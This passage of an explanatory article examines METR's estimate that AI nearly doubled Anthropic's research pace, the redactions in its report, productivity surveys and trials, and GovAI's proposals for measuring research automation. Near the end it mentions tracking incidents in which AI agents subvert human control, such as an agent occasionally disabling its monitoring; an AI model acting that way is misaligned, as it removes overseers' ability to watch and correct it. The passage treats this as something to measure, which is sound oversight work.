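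Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and less by working autonomously, though METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. This supports Paleka's argument. If METR's estimate is roughly right, a company's progress nearly doubled, mostly because of AI, while AI still could not do the most important parts of the work alone.

METR found no evidence that bottlenecks in algorithms, data or compute, whether for training or experiments, would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it is not confident in its assessment. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't judge how strong it is.

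### The redactions and the response

METR's full report was about 100 pages long before Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks.

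The safety argument is reasonable, since a precise description of what speeds up research would be useful to any competitor. But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's business, so an outsider can't tell which reason applied to a particular passage. Showing the full report to a second group of reviewers would address this without making it public. thezvi supports a more forceful version, in which Congress would subpoena the report.

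Brinsa is more concerned about delay. If a model is already helping to build its successor when outsiders first learn that it exists, oversight would have been most useful before disclosure. METR's study had this weakness despite its unusual access. It described the situation in October, but readers learned of it in November, when the company may already have had newer models.

The result surprised some people who follow the subject closely. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. Thezvi thinks the result was foreseeable from what AI companies had already said. Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data on automation and concluded that Claude could be leading the company's research by mid-2027, and that research could plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year.

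Todd's dates are possible, but the METR study only weakly supports them. It mostly describes AI helping people, and the work that remains for people is likely to be the hardest to automate. A company can also double its pace of progress and then stay at that pace. For the acceleration to continue, each generation of models has to speed up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement.

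### Why Anthropic's own figures were lower

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it said it had seen no sustained doubling of its pace of development due to AI. METR's estimate six weeks later concerns a different quantity, so it does not necessarily contradict Anthropic's statement, although it may appear to.

Some of the difference is due to timing. METR's analysis included models that finished training in September or October, and a company can't call a change sustained until it has lasted for a while.

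The more important difference is what each statement compares. METR's 1.9 compares recent progress with earlier progress, whatever the cause. Anthropic's September statement was about the effect of AI, so it requires comparing the company's speed with what it would be without AI. The historical comparison understates AI's effect if a company's progress would have slowed down without AI, and overstates it if progress would have sped up anyway, for example because of hiring.

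METR's own numbers can be used to estimate the effect of AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, and 80% of the extra 0.9 is due to AI, then AI accounts for 0.72 and other causes for 0.18. Without AI, progress would have been 1.18 times as fast as before. AI therefore made it about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been (1.9/1.18). The same calculation for METR's wider range gives these results:

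| Progress compared with the earlier rate | Without AI | Speed-up due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.06 times | 1.2 |
| 1.9 times | 1.18 times | 1.6 |
| 3 times | 1.4 times | 2.1 |

The middle row fits the estimate of at least 1.5 that thezvi attributes to the September system card. Anthropic may therefore have been right that AI had not doubled the company's pace, even if METR is right that the pace had nearly doubled. But the last row shows that a doubling due to AI is also possible.

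Anthropic's policy threshold is easier to meet than a doubling due to AI alone, because automation only has to account for a substantial part of the doubling. A 1.9-fold acceleration that is mostly due to AI comes very close, and a twofold acceleration is well inside METR's confidence interval. However, the policy uses a stricter baseline than METR did, because it requires a doubling of the fastest rate Anthropic achieved without significant help from AI. If Anthropic was unusually slow in 2024 and early 2025, its pace could have doubled by METR's comparison without meeting the policy's threshold.

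Ajeya Cotra of METR read the study and Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the policy's threshold. That is a fair reading, but the evidence is uncertain, and an equally careful person could conclude that the company was slightly short of the threshold. Anthropic itself declared the threshold met in November, based on a forecast. McCandlish had promised that the company would publish its own analysis of how fast it is progressing, including where it stands against the policy.

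### What surveys and trials can measure

Employees' estimates are much higher than anything in the benchmark data. In informal emoji polls on Slack in October, Anthropic staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into their answers.

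A twelvefold gain for individuals could be consistent with a twofold gain for the company. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast. The gap between these figures isn't in itself a reason to dismiss the polls, though this doesn't show that they are accurate.

A better reason is that people can be wrong about even the direction of the effect. In 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers who, when allowed AI, mainly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The abstract, reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, describes 246 tasks in projects the developers had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI for each task.

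The developers predicted that AI would reduce the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated the reduction at 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer with AI. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted reductions of 39% and 38%, respectively.

The slowdown is now mostly of historical interest, because the models were far weaker than those of late 2026 and the developers knew their projects unusually well, which left less for an assistant to contribute. The gap between what the developers believed and what was measured is more relevant, because nothing suggests that people have since become good at judging how long a task would have taken without AI.

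Such trials have become harder to run because they require people to do some tasks without AI, and fewer people are willing to as AI becomes more useful. Those who are unwilling may decline to take part, or leave out the tasks they most want AI's help with. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) discusses newer data on software developers, and METR has since changed the design of its experiment because of this selection problem.

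Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the others. Across all ten, it would save a quarter of the time. But if the developer submits only the five tasks that AI doesn't speed up, because they don't mind doing those by hand, the trial will find no benefit. Surveys probably overstate the effect of AI, but a randomised trial can understate it in this way, and the understatement is likely to grow as models improve.

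Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure only how quickly individuals finish tasks. To measure how AI affects a company's progress, an experimenter would have to withhold AI from whole research teams for months. Leading developers are unlikely to agree to that while competing with each other, so evaluators will probably have to keep combining imperfect evidence.

### Measuring automation inside a company

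One way to get better evidence is to track how research is changing as it happens. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, from the research organisation GovAI, argues that existing data, mainly capability benchmarks, may not reflect how much research companies automate or what the consequences are. It recommends that companies and outside organisations start tracking other measures, with support from governments. These include the capital share of research spending, how researchers divide their time, and incidents in which AI systems subvert human control.

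The capital share is the proportion of a company's research budget spent on things like chips rather than people. If a company spends $4 billion on computing and $1 billion on researchers, its capital share is 80%. When agents can do some of the researchers' work, the company will probably shift money towards running them. That shift would show that the company trusts agents enough to pay for them, whereas a capability test can only show that they are able to do the job. But the share also rises when chips become more expensive or training runs get larger, so it would help to separate the cost of running research agents from the cost of training.

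Data on how a company's researchers spend their time would show where the bottlenecks are. If they used to spend 40% of their time on coding and now spend 5%, even an agent that codes instantly can save them only that 5%, so the next improvement in coding scores should cause less concern than the last. If they now spend most of their time checking agents' work, the agents' reliability has become the bottleneck, and a model that needs less checking could suddenly accelerate research. Evaluators could put more weight on the abilities that matter at that company, such as finding bugs in an experiment. Time records would also show when researchers start checking less, which might mean that the agents have improved or that the researchers have become careless.

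Incidents of subversion would show how agents behave, which a test of ability doesn't measure. If two agents are equally excellent at research, one that occasionally disables its monitoring poses a different risk from one that never does. A raw count of incidents can mislead, because a company that looks harder will find more, and one that runs ten times as many agents should expect about ten times as many incidents even if the agents' behaviour hasn't changed. It would be more informative to report incidents per thousand hours of agent work, along with how much of that work someone checked.

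GovAI also wants to know whether automation speeds up capabilities research more than safety research, and whether people's ability to oversee AI R&D keeps pace. Faster research would be much less dangerous if safety work and oversight kept up with it.

Some figures that companies already publish are less useful than they look. Anthropic said in August that Claude writes a large majority of the code the company adds to its products and internal systems. If AI writes 80% of a company's code, people may be writing as much as before while AI adds four times that amount, or the total may be unchanged, with people writing a fifth of what they used to. Either way, the percentage doesn't show whether the code led to better models.

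The share of tasks that people fully delegate to AI also doesn't show how much it helps them. Shibu (2025) reports in *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* that when Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers in August 2025, they said they could fully delegate up to 20% of their work, mainly the tedious parts. They also said that AI helped them get more done and succeed at technical tasks outside their usual expertise. Counting only fully delegated tasks would have left out most of that help.
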